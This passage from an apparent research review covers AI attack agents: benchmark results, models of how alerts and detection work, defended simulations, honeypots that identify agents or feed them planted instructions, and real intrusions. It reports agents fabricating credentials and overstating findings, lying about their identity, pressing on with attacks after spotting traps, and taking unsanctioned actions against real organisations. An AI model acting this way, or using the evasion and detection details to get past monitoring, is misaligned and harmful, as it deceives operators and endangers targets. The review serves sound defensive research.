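| Single tasks: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Long scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect at the single network tasks but failed almost three-quarters of its attempts at the long scenarios. GPT-6 Astra more than doubled that success rate and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. It still failed about four attempts in ten, mostly on scenarios it solved in other attempts, which suggests unreliable execution or planning more than missing knowledge. Some of these failures may have had other causes, because the scenarios can include monitoring tools that respond to the attacker.

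These results do little to confirm or refute the earlier findings about waste. In the Incalmo project's audit, up to 90% of commands were irrelevant. An agent that wasted the same share of a 100-million-token budget would still have 10 million tokens for useful work, while the largest run with the Incalmo harness used about 5.75 million input tokens. A model may therefore complete more attacks because it makes fewer mistakes or because it has enough tokens to make more of them, and the number of complete runs does not distinguish between these explanations.

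Falling costs are better evidence of less waste. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy was 61% below GPT-6 Astra's, and both models succeeded every time. Irregular likewise found that GPT-6 Astra's successful runs on a separate set of real software and devices were substantially cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same assumed price per token. The savings could come from fewer dead ends, shorter reasoning or more efficient tools, and neither comparison separates these causes.

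### No penalty for noisy actions

The networks in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no active defenders or defensive software, and AISI doesn't penalise agents for actions that would set off an alarm. Repeated scans and failed logins therefore use only time and tokens, which favours trial and error.

Automated protection on Zero Energy's machines could block some actions, but no security team investigated alerts or removed the attacker. A blocked agent could keep trying other approaches until its budget ran out. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run of 15.4 hours would have given a real team a long time to respond, though the test can't show whether a team would have noticed anything.

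Even a small penalty for conspicuous actions could change the results. Suppose two agents get perfect scores on an undefended range, one taking 20 conspicuous actions and the other 200. If each such action had a 1% chance of provoking a response that ended the attack, the first agent would avoid a response about 82% of the time and the second about 13% of the time.

Better planning also doesn't guarantee better evasion. On Irregular's single tasks that test evasion, GPT-6 Astra had a success rate of 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol had 51%, even though Astra's score on the long scenarios was more than double Sol's.

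## Tests with alarms and active defenders

In the few experiments that include a defender, repeated actions can attract attention, but so can some of the actions an attacker most needs. These results only partly support the expectation that wasteful agents are easier to notice because any wasted command may set off an alarm.

### A simple model of alerts

As in the earlier comparison of agents taking 20 and 200 conspicuous actions, suppose every command has the same independent chance $p$ of causing an alert. The chance of at least one alert in $n$ commands is

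$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, an agent that runs 100 commands has a 63% chance of triggering an alert. If it needed only 20 of those commands, leaving out the other 80 would cut that chance to 18%.

Real commands differ greatly in visibility, however. In the Incalmo project's audit, the irrelevant commands included tidying the attacker's own machine, which the target's defender couldn't see, and guessing passwords, which normally leaves a record of each failed login. If command $i$ has its own alert probability $p_i$, the formula becomes

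$$P=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Two agents that waste the same share of their commands can run very different risks of triggering an alert. If each failed login has a 2% chance of triggering one, 80 failed logins make an alert about 80% likely, while 80 commands on the attacker's own machine add no risk.

Alerts are also correlated. Many detection rules count events and trigger an alert at a threshold, so nine failed logins may cause no alert, the tenth may be almost certain to cause one, and a thousand more may only extend that alert.

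Alerts also have no effect if defenders ignore them. If each command has a 1% chance of raising an alert, and defenders investigate one alert in ten, chosen at random, each command has a 0.1% chance of leading to an investigation. A run of 100 commands leads to an investigation only about 10% of the time.

Finally, a fast agent may finish before anyone responds. Suppose an attack takes 100 commands and the 50th triggers the first alert. If the agent runs one command a minute, the alert comes after 50 minutes and the defender has another 50 to stop the attack. If it runs ten a minute, the alert comes after only 5 minutes, but the defender has just 5 more to respond.

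The number of actions, the number of alerts and the time to detection are easy to confuse. The number of actions depends only on the attacker. The number of alerts also depends on the defender's monitoring systems and their settings. Time to detection runs from the attacker's first action until the defender notices something, so it also depends on the attacker's speed and the defender's attention.

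### Early simulations with fixed rules

In *Out of the Cage*, Rigaki, Lukàš and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 against a defender in NetSecGame, a simulated network they built. The attacker chooses among five types of action: scanning a network, finding a machine's services, exploiting a service, searching for data and copying data out. In these tests, every valid action succeeded.

The defender sees every action and follows fixed rules. Each type of action is limited in total, in a row and as a share of recent actions. Once an agent exceeds any of these limits, each further action of that type has a set chance of being detected. Repeating the same exploit or data search too many times leads to automatic detection. Any detection ends the attempt. *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents* (2023) describes the built-in defender in an older simulation, Microsoft's CyberBattleSim,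 which works from a fixed probability model.

The table shows results on the larger of two networks, with at most 60 actions per attempt.

| Agent | Wins without a defender | Wins with a defender | Attempts ending in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19% | 2% | 94% |
| Random choice without repeats | 41% | 10% | 84% |
| Q-learning | 59% | 71% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 50% | 43% |

The two random agents differ only in whether they repeat actions, so comparing them isolates the effect of repetition. Without repeats, detection fell from 94% to 84% and wins rose from 2% to 10%. Part of this effect follows from the rules, which count repeats. The defender still caught the agent without repeats in most attempts, so agents were often detected for reasons other than exact repetition.

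The detection rates for the smaller network are less reliable. The random agent without repeats won 55% of attempts there with no defender and 16% with one, a drop of 39 percentage points, yet the reported detection rate is only 16%. A defender that acts only by ending attempts can't prevent more wins than the number of attempts it ends.

GPT-4's percentages come from 30 attempts, of which it won 15 and lost 13 to detection. Its instructions included nothing about avoiding the defender. It sometimes checked all the machines for services one after another, which would be a sensible way to explore an undefended network but could trigger the rule on consecutive actions.

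The Q-learning agent, which learned by trial and error over 50,000 attempts, won more often with a defender than without one. Rigaki and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid repetition because of the penalty for detection. GPT-4 couldn't learn this way because it began each attempt with no memory of earlier ones.

*Hackphyr* (Rigaki, Catania and Garcia, 2024) added a 7-billion-parameter model trained for the game and a harder network with three subnetworks. On that network, the defender cut GPT-4's win rate from 82% to 36% and the smaller model's from 50% to 23%.

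The same study counted an action as good if it changed what the agent knew or controlled. For three versions of the small model, each trained without one part of the training data, the share of good actions rose when a defender was present, from 7% to 23%, from 40% to 55% and from 35% to 57%. This is probably because the defender ended attempts before the agents ran out of useful things to do. A high share of good actions in a defended run therefore does not necessarily mean that the agent is careful.

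The version with 57% good actions also won less often against the defender than the one with 55%. Rigaki and colleagues don't report detection rates for these versions, so the comparison can't show whether those with a higher share of good actions were harder to detect.

A later release of the simulation supports agents that learn to defend the network by monitoring traffic and blocking attackers. Stratosphere Laboratory's *NetSecGame*, which announces the release, gives no results for these defenders.

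### A defender and a judge in every round

*ZERO-APT* (Zheng and Zhu, 2026) replaces the fixed rules with a language-model defender that reads event logs from real Windows machines. The attacking agent starts with an ordinary user's access and has a goal such as stealing credentials or reaching a second machine. In each round, the attacker carries out a short plan, and the defender examines one minute of logs and decides whether an intrusion has taken place. A third agent, the judge, sees both sides' records and scores the defender's evidence from 0 to 100.

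A score of 75 or more wins the round for the defender. The attacker then gets no credit for that round's results and may not reuse the actions the defender identified. The judge also sends the attacker a written ruling that includes the evidence against it. The attacker, defender and judge all use Claude Opus 4.7.

The defender has three levels. The table shows ZERO-APT's results over 100 runs at each level, 20 in each of five scenarios.

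| Level | What the defender has | Successful attacks | Rounds with a correct detection | Rounds with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logs that include ordinary activity, no detection rules | 94% | 3.3% | 47.8% |
| 2 | Logs of the attacker's activity only, four detection rules | 77% | 31.4% | 3.8% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus information about the attacker's methods | 52% | 49.1% | 2.7% |

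Better detection clearly made attacks harder, but the false-alarm rates at levels 2 and 3 are unrealistically low. The logs at those levels contained no ordinary activity, so the defender couldn't mistake an employee's work for an attack. On a company network, the defender would have to find the same evidence among the actions of many legitimate users.

Detection also had milder consequences for the attacker than it would against a security team. The defender never removed the agent from the network, and in most scenarios a detected agent lost the round and continued. Runs lasted about four rounds on average. If rounds were independent, a 31.4% detection rate would give a four-round run a 78% chance of at least one detection, so only about 22% of such runs would have survived if the first detection had ended the attack. Under the same assumption, more than half of the runs would have included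 both a detection and a success, since 77% of the attacks at level 2 succeeded.

In one published run, the defender caught the agent in rounds 1 and 3. Each time, the agent read the ruling, changed its approach, and went undetected in the next round. It reached its goal in round 4. Although it lost round 1, it kept the information it had gathered in that round.

Across the runs, about 66% of such changes of plan led to a completed subgoal, although this figure includes changes the agent made because a precondition was missing. When Zheng and Zhu merged the agent's planning and execution into one loop and removed the judge's feedback, the figure fell to 19% and overall success fell from 79% to 42%. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two modifications. Agents would probably recover less often in a real attack, because real defenders don't tell intruders how they detected them.

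### Failed commands and detection

*ZERO-APT* also reports how often commands failed because an earlier step had not set up the conditions they needed. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing wasted commands with detection.

| System | Failed commands | Rounds with a correct detection, level 2 | Successful attacks, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 5.1% | About 72% | 20% |
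| ZERO-APT | 10.3% | 31.4% | 77% |
| Claude Code | 27.4% | About 32% | 63% |
| PentestGPT | 38.6% | About 40% | 41% |

Aurora, the classical planner described earlier, had the fewest failed commands but by far the highest detection rate. It planned its whole attack in advance and couldn't change course when the defender noticed it. Among the other three systems, the detection rate rose with the share of failed commands, but Claude Code's detection rate was almost the same as ZERO-APT's even though its share of failed commands was more than twice as high.

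Four systems are too few to establish a relationship, and they differ in many other ways. The two columns also come from different sets of runs, because the failure rates combine scenarios at all three defender levels. Like HackSynth's command error rate, the failure rate does not count irrelevant commands that run without errors.

Some evidence suggests that longer attacks give the defender more opportunities to detect them. At level 1, nearly all the correct detections came from the scenario in which the researchers had blocked the main route. The agent needed four to six rounds there, compared with two or three in the other scenarios. This fits the simple alert model, but the detection rate was only 3.3%, so the pattern is based on very few detections.

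Without its library of prepared actions, ZERO-APT's share of failed commands rose from 10.3% to 29.9%, its average run grew from 4.0 to 5.2 rounds, and its success rate fell from 79% to 48%. Zheng and Zhu attribute part of the drop in success to extra exploration that exposed the agent. They don't report the detection rate for this version, which would have tested the effect of waste more directly. The agent may have failed mainly because its commands didn't work.

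### Imitating known attack groups

In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) let the defender respond. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five known attack groups, including Russia's APT28 and North Korea's Lazarus Group. Each version attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a military exercise. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model. It had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attack began, and could then change passwords, block addresses and isolate machines. The researchers ran each of the 20 combinations once, for about six hours.

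The attackers broke into the company network in all ten runs.

| Defender | Imitated group | Time to first detection | Machines compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias2-mini | APT28 | 8 minutes | 12 |
| Opus 4.6 | APT41 | 21 minutes | 4 |
| Opus 4.6 | APT28 | 30 minutes | 6 |
| alias2-mini | APT29 | 35 minutes | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | APT44 | 49 minutes | 2 |
| alias2-mini | APT44 | 2 hours | 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | APT29 | 2 hours | 3 |
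| Opus 4.6 | Lazarus Group | Never | 8 |
| alias2-mini | APT41 | Never | 11 |
| alias2-mini | Lazarus Group | Never | 10 |

Balassone and colleagues conclude that detection time was a poor predictor of the outcome. The fastest detection came in the defender's worst defeat, when the attacker took over every machine, including the defender's own. Detection may still have helped somewhat, since attackers compromised an average of 6.1 machines in the seven runs with a detection and 9.7 in the three without. However, two of those three runs had the weaker defender, whose other shortcomings may explain the difference.

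On the military network, the attackers compromised nothing in nine of the ten runs. In the tenth, they took two machines after the defender's session had ended. Barriers between parts of the network were the main protection, and they held whether or not the defender noticed the attack. In one run, alias2-mini never detected an attacker that made more than 80,000 login attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of raising an alert, at least one alert would have been practically certain. The paper doesn't establish whether the monitoring software raised no alert or the model overlooked one. Opus 4.6 noticed an attacker that made more than 50,000 attempts, but only after about 90 minutes.

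Network scans and repeated failed logins triggered detection most often. The failed logins would often count as waste in an audit of commands, but nearly all the relevant and correct commands in the early Incalmo audit were scans. An agent that issued no irrelevant commands might therefore still be easy to notice.

On the company network, one attacking agent found another route to the main administrative server after the defender restricted access to it. The defender expelled another attacker from a mail server, but that attacker kept control of other machines. On the military network, the agents ran out of workable options and began scanning repetitively well before the session ended. This resembles the repetition in the trajectory audits, and a defender would see continuing suspicious traffic from an attacker that was making no progress.

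Preparation helped the defenders more than fast detection did. In eight of the ten company runs, attackers took over the defender's management software using the system's default passwords. Balassone and colleagues found that changing such passwords in advance was the most effective defensive action in the experiment. Some defenders also harmed themselves. One caused five incidents by making overly aggressive security changes, and another locked itself out.

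The study included no undefended runs, so it can't show how much the defenders contributed overall. The group's earlier work on the same two networks did include undefended runs, and found that AI defenders lowered attackers' success rates by 0% to 55%. Each combination had only one run, so the differences between individual rows in the table could easily be due to chance.

### One agent under two monitoring systems

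The number of alerts can vary even when the attacker's actions stay the same. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, engineers let agents search for weaknesses in a test copy of the institute's research platform. The copy contained no real data, but its detection systems were identical to the live platform's. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to read information off-limits to such a user.

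A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. More advanced monitoring, which scanned the cloud environment and had a sensor on its machines, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to take on other credentials and unexpected traffic leaving the test environment.

AISI doesn't report whether the repeated attempts failed, so they may have been wasted effort or part of the successful attack, a chain of five steps that gave an ordinary user access to other people's data. The case study also omits the number of actions and alerts, the time to the first alert, and which steps of the chain the monitoring caught. But it shows that a defender can't treat a lack of alerts as evidence that no agent is active.

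### The missing link between waste and alerts

None of the studies covered here links the share of irrelevant commands to the number of alerts. Each measures something different.

| Study | Actions | Alerts or detections | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Out of the Cage* | At most 60 per attempt | Share of attempts ending in detection | Not reported |
| *ZERO-APT* | Average number of rounds | Share of rounds with a correct detection | Not reported |
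| *Synthetic APTs* | Login attempts in some runs | First detection only | Reported for each run where available |
| AISI's cloud case study | Not reported | Examples from two monitoring systems | Not reported |

Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, say almost nothing is known about attack agents' signatures and behaviour. They expect agents to vary their behaviour so much that defenders will find it harder to recognise them from known patterns. Balassone and colleagues found more uniform behaviour. Their agents did the same early scanning and password guessing whichever group they imitated. But these agents all used the same model and harness, so others could behave differently.

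Researchers could measure whether irrelevant commands raise more alerts than relevant ones on a test network with a reference solution, a normal monitoring system and realistic user activity. They would label each command as relevant or irrelevant and match every alert to the commands that caused it. They would also need to compare relevant and irrelevant commands of the same type, because a higher alert rate for irrelevant commands might only mean that more of them are logins, which trigger alerts more often than file searches do.

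Irrelevant commands could cause most of the alerts even if each relevant command were more likely to cause one. For example, if 80 irrelevant commands caused 8 alerts and 20 relevant ones caused 6, the alert rates would be 10% and 30%.

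## Decoy systems and real intrusions

An alert can warn a defender about an intruder without revealing whether the intruder is a person, a script or an agent. A honeypot gives clearer evidence because nobody has a legitimate reason to use it. The defender also controls what the attacker sees there, and can use this to identify an agent or mislead it.

### How habits identify a model

Many of an agent's choices have little effect on whether its attack works. For example, it can list a folder before or after checking its privileges, and it can word a log entry in many ways. Models make these choices differently because of their training, so a record of the choices is evidence of which model made them.

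Agents doing harmless tasks also have recognisable habits. In *Known By Their Actions* (2026), a classifier identified which of 14 models was running a web-browsing agent from the actions and timings that a website can record. This assumes the site already knows that the visitor is an agent. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that ten coding agents were identifiable by their working habits. Similar models had similar habits, which could make them hard to tell apart.

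*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes Trace, an earlier classifier by Ediga and Chattopadhyay that identifies an attack agent's model family from the shell commands it runs on a honeypot. Trace was right in 98% of sessions, but the test covered only seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario that resembled a capture-the-flag task. The classifier had also trained on sessions of the same kind from those models. The result doesn't show whether Trace would recognise another version of the same model, or the same version on a different task.

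### Honeypots that require informative actions

Pasquini and colleagues designed honeypot services in which an agent has to do something revealing to get what it wants. They define how informative a step $g$ is as

$$\delta(g)=\mathbb{E}_{c\neq c'}\left[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),g(A_{c'})\big)\right]$$

Here $A_c$ is an agent with a particular model and harness, and $g(A_c)$ is the probability distribution of what it enters at that step. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. The formula averages this distance over pairs of different agents. A value of 0 means all agents have the same distribution, and 1 means no two agents ever enter the same thing.

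Suppose one agent tries the username "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30% of the time, while another tries each half the time. The total variation distance between them is $\tfrac12(0.2+0.2)=0.2$. A defender who sees one attempt and considers both agents equally likely can identify the right one at most $(1+0.2)/2=60\%$ of the time. An agent has far more options when writing a paragraph than when choosing a username, so the distance can be much larger.

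One of the honeypots imitates a server that issues credentials for installing software. Before releasing the credentials, it requires the agent to name its model and write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to reverse the change. These requests resemble ordinary company procedure and don't require the agent to abandon its task.

Agents gave their true model name at some point in 89% of runs, but they also gave at least one false name in 32%. Most of the false names were retired models, placeholders or company names. Thirteen of the 15 models claimed at least once to be the same retired version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried to open 123 sessions under 69 names or spellings and gave its true name only once. Pasquini and colleagues therefore identified each agent's model by the first name it gave that was not on a list of common false ones. If there was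 no such name, they compared short sequences of letters in the agent's writing with samples from each model.

The table shows how often each kind of evidence identified the right model. Guessing at random among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time.

| Honeypot service | Stated name only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| Desk for approving changes | 90% | 54% | 92% |
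| Remote login server | 84% | Not collected | – |

Combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% when the classifier had never seen the agent's harness or type of task. Most of that accuracy comes from agents naming themselves, and the writing adds only two or three percentage points.

The writing matters more when an agent hides its identity. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to do so, the names the models gave became unreliable, but their writing still identified the right model in 77% of runs, compared with 81% for the same models without the instruction. Both figures are well above the 54% in the table, perhaps because this test used one task and fewer models. They suggest that concealment made little difference, but they are weaker evidence of how well the method would work on an unknown attacker.

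A separate honeypot correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. Harnesses differ in how long they let a command run, whether they send several requests at once, and whether they mask passwords before the model reads them. About half of the correct identifications relied on weaker signs that the model could also have produced. The Claude Code harness ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate the two.

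Masking also affects an agent's grounding. If the harness shortens a password in the server's response, the model may try to log in with the shortened version and mistake the failed login for evidence about the target.

Accuracy could be lower against real attackers. The researchers refined their honeypots in repeated tests with five of the 15 models, so the honeypots may work better on those models than on new ones. In a small trial on the internet, the researchers recorded what appeared to be a DeepSeek-V4.1 agent in a harness they had not tested, but they couldn't check the identification as they could in the laboratory. Even a correct identification covers only the model and harness, which many unrelated attackers can use.

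### From planted instructions to false evidence

A honeypot can also use prompt injection, which means planting text in its responses that an agent may mistake for instructions.

In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues used prompt injection as a defence in a system called Mantis. Mantis ran decoys alongside a machine's real services, including a file server that accepted anonymous logins and a web page with an obvious database flaw. The researchers chose weaknesses common in capture-the-flag puzzles, which models would have learned from their training data. An agent that went straight for the most familiar weakness would therefore reach a decoy first.

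Mantis sent its planted text only after the agent had exploited a decoy. By then the agent was clearly hostile, and agents proved easier to steer once they had made some progress. The text could trap the agent in an endless series of pointless actions or lead it to compromise the attacker's own machine. Mantis was effective in more than 95% of tests against agents using GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models.

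Newer models resist this kind of deception better. In their 2026 study, Pasquini and colleagues ran five models against different versions of the credential server. When the service required agents to give their model name, they gave the true one in 14 of 15 runs. A published prompt injection asking for the same information obtained no true names in 30 runs. The researchers checked 21 of those 30 runs for signs of suspicion, excluding those in which a machine's name had revealed the experiment. The agent recognised the prompt injection in all 21, and in 12 it therefore called the machine a honeypot or trap.

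These agents reported the deception to their operators but kept attacking. An agent can therefore interpret an observation correctly and still continue with a plan that the observation has undermined. But the test used one standard prompt and asked for a name instead of trying to sabotage the attack, so it doesn't show how well Mantis would work now.

A failed prompt injection can expose the honeypot, so several recent designs use false evidence without planted instructions. *AgentTrap* (2026) bases each false response on what the agent has already done, so the deception stays consistent over several steps. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) moves a suspected attacker to an isolated copy of the service. The paper also cites AgentSnare, which leads agents to a simulated machine. AgentSnare's evaluation reported no real exploitation on 15 web attack tasks, even when agents had three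 attempts at each.

Evidence that decoys stop agents needs a comparison with an equally secure system that has no decoys, because the system's ordinary protections might have stopped the agent anyway. *Optional Traps* (2026) includes this comparison and notes that few other studies do. Its decoys are ordinary fake files and services, and a planted credential that reveals anyone who uses it.

An agent with good grounding can also recognise these decoys if it knows what to look for. *Rouxii* (2026) tested whether information about deception improves an agent's judgement. According to Pasquini and colleagues' summary, the agent correctly identified common open-source honeypots in 97% of cases with that information and in 19% without it.

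This difference matters because using even one decoy can reveal an attacker. Suppose an agent avoids every decoy it recognises and has the same independent chance of recognising each one. If it comes across five decoys, it has an 86% chance of avoiding them all at a recognition rate of 97%, and almost no chance at 19%. At the higher rate, the defender would need about 23 decoys in the agent's path for an even chance of catching it.

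*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* treats recognizing honeypots as part of planning. An agent can use signs of deception to decide whether a machine is worth more effort, whereas a fixed script may continue regardless. An agent that mistakes a real machine for a honeypot could leave it alone, which would protect that machine.

### An espionage campaign in Anthropic's records

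Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

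Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted the data it collected. Much of the long-term planning took place outside the model. People chose the targets and approved the major steps, such as exploiting a flaw or using stolen credentials to reach other machines. The attackers' harness divided each attack into small tasks, tracked progress and moved the attack from one phase to the next.

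In one sequence, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person contributed at most about 14% of the total time, but this is a poor measure of their share of the planning, because a brief decision can determine what the agent does for the next few hours.

Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. These errors resemble the false successes in the trajectory audits, but here the human attackers had to do the validator's work of checking results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

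Anthropic doesn't report how many claims were false, so the error rate can't be compared with those in the audits. The company suggests that other frontier models probably behave similarly, but its records cover only the use of Claude. The campaign also predates the models that invent tool results less often.

### Intrusions recorded at the target

Researchers at Sysdig, a cloud security company, recorded the commands that reached target machines. They couldn't see the attacker's prompts or the model's reasoning, so they inferred from the commands that an agent was responsible.

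*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes Sysdig's first such case, from 10 May 2026. The attacker broke into an internet-facing notebook program, found cloud credentials on the machine and used them to get a login key for another server. From there, the attacker copied an internal database in less than two minutes.

One group of commands began with a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do". Clark interprets this as a planning note the model left among its commands. Many commands separated and shortened their output in ways that would make it easier for a model to read. The agent showed good grounding when it read a database password from a file and used it in later commands, and when it chose a stored secret from a list it had just requested.

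Clark finds weaker grounding in the agent's choice of database tables. The table names suggested Langflow, a program for building AI applications, although nothing on the server identified the application that used the database. One of the tables, for credentials, doesn't exist in Langflow. Clark concludes that the agent was guessing from general knowledge. But the agent had requested a list of the tables eight seconds before it copied the first one, and may have read the names there. Clark doesn't report what the list contained.

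The timing also leaves unclear how much of the attack the agent ran. The published timestamps cover about 69 minutes, but Clark's summary says "under one hour". Clark also gives two figures, 4 minutes and 48 minutes, for the pause before the attacker first used the cloud credentials. Morin (2026) argues in *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, also from Sysdig, that noticeable breaks indicate human decisions, while an agent doesn't pause. By that standard, a 48-minute gap would suggest a person was involved. Clark claims only that an agent ran the stages after the initial break-in, and the evidence is strongest for the final two minutes.

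*Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, 2026) describes the second case, in which an agent broke out of the isolated environment around an application on 29 May and copied passwords and keys stored for a whole group of machines. The agent checked several possible ways out before choosing one. It also tested its assumption that its scripts would arrive intact by sending harmless messages first.

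The same agent read a marker that researchers had planted in an error message and sent a request to the address it mentioned. Clark argues that a person would have skipped over it. This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than the Mantis results, because an attacker exploring an unfamiliar system has good reason to try a new address. The request still helped the researchers recognise the agent.

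### An extortion attempt with a missing key

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first ransomware operation run by an agent. The agent entered through a Langflow server, then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration items, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. The operation involved more than 600 distinct scripts or commands, many with comments explaining their purpose.

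The agent recovered well from a failed login. It had created an administrator account, but the password didn't work. It tested two possible explanations, changed how it generated the password's stored form, and sent a corrected script 31 seconds after the failure. The next login succeeded. Lohrasbi and colleagues would count this as real adaptation.

Its plan for the extortion was much worse. The script generated a random encryption key and displayed it once, but never saved it or sent it anywhere. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the data even by paying, though the key might have survived if the agent's harness recorded the output. If the operator intended to sell the victim a working key, the plan would fail even if every command succeeded.

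The agent also wrote that it had backed up the victim's data to another server, but Clark found no evidence of a backup. The payment address in the ransom note is a standard example in Bitcoin documentation, so the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address also belongs to a working wallet, so the operator could have supplied it. Clark couldn't determine which explanation was right.

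A person may have made some of the most important decisions in the operation before the recorded commands began, although Sysdig describes it as driven by a model from end to end. Morin writes that a human pointed the agent at a target, and Clark doesn't know where the agent got the administrator login for the database server.

Clark (2026) reports in *JADEPUFFER evolves* that the same operator returned to the same Langflow server later in July. The agent couldn't download its encryption program, so it wrote scripts to get around the problem. It revised them over about five and a half minutes, with each version correcting a fault in the last. The final script included a trial run and a check of the result. Clark found no evidence of data theft.

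The operator had also replaced the improvised encryption with a finished program that saves the key in a form the attacker can recover. As with Incalmo's task executors, the model no longer had to work out that part of the attack.

### A failed campaign in an attacker's own logs

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained a more complete record in 2026 because an agent shared the wrong folder. The agent was running DeepSeek in a harness called Hermes Agent. When its operator asked for a file server, the agent's command worked, but it started the server in the operator's home folder and exposed the attack logs, tools and account keys.

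Logs from a session on 7 May show the agent choosing its own targets. It found 84 Langflow servers and identified one with a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because the servers lacked the settings it required. The agent judged the remaining servers unlikely to be exploitable and gave up on Langflow. It then compared ten families of software and chose n8n, a program for automating workflows, partly because a published exploit for it was popular.

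A search found 25,209 exposed n8n systems in China. The agent sampled about 100 addresses, checked around 40 and found three running vulnerable versions. It noticed only afterwards, when it reread the exploit, that the attack needed a form that anyone could use without logging in. It checked more than 50 other systems and found no such form before the log ended.

The agent avoided one common planning failure by quickly abandoning a poor target, but it later chose targets before checking all the preconditions of the attack. A classical planner that listed the open form as a precondition would have avoided this mistake.

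Unit 42 describes the margin of failure as narrow, because systems with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. The log isn't enough to confirm or refute this. If the agent had checked a random sample of 50 working systems and found no open forms, up to about 6% of all the systems could still have had one, or roughly 1,500 of those in China. But the sample wasn't necessarily random, and many systems never responded.

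Working manually, the same attacker took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The manual attacks used different flaws against different targets, so these results don't show that a person planned better than the agent.

Agents can also go beyond what their operators want. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs in July 2026. AISI couldn't establish when the agents understood that their actions were real, so it is unclear whether they misjudged the limits of the task or disregarded them.

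### Which attacks become evidence

Each group of investigators saw a different part of the attacks.

| Source of the evidence | What it revealed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's records | How the attackers used Claude | Any use of other companies' models |
| Target machines monitored by Sysdig | Commands and the targets' responses | The attacker's prompts, model and human decisions |
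| The server found by Unit 42 | Session logs, tools and settings | Files the attacker had deleted |

None of these sources provides a random sample of attack agents. Suppose half of all agents are careless, and defenders catch 50% of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Careless agents would make up about 91% of those caught, so a study of the caught agents would greatly overestimate how often agents leave comments, repeat failed actions or trust planted text.

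Sysdig used explanatory comments, rapid corrections and responses to planted text as evidence that a model was in control. Agents without these habits could pass for people or ordinary scripts, so Sysdig's reports can't show how common the habits are among agents.

Decoys may also have affected which agents Sysdig saw. The agents in the second intrusion and in JADEPUFFER both responded to planted text, and the JADEPUFFER operator found the same Langflow server still vulnerable weeks later, so the entry machines in both cases were probably honeypots or closely monitored systems. Agents that recognised them and left would be missing from the reports.

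Security companies also choose which attacks to publish, and they have a commercial interest in threats their products address. Sysdig presents the May intrusion, the container escape and the ransomware operation as firsts of some kind, and it recommends the type of monitoring it sells. Routine attacks and uninteresting failures are less likely to be published, though Sysdig's observations can still be accurate. Brandefense (2026), another security company, notes that the account of JADEPUFFER comes from a single vendor and that no government agency or independent authority has confirmed it.

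One well-documented intrusion is enough to show that an agent can make a particular error outside the laboratory. Estimating how often agents make that error would require counting all attacks, including unnoticed ones. Pasquini and colleagues plan a larger network of honeypots to track the models and harnesses that attackers use. The network would provide more systematic counts, but only of agents that reach the honeypots and interact with them.
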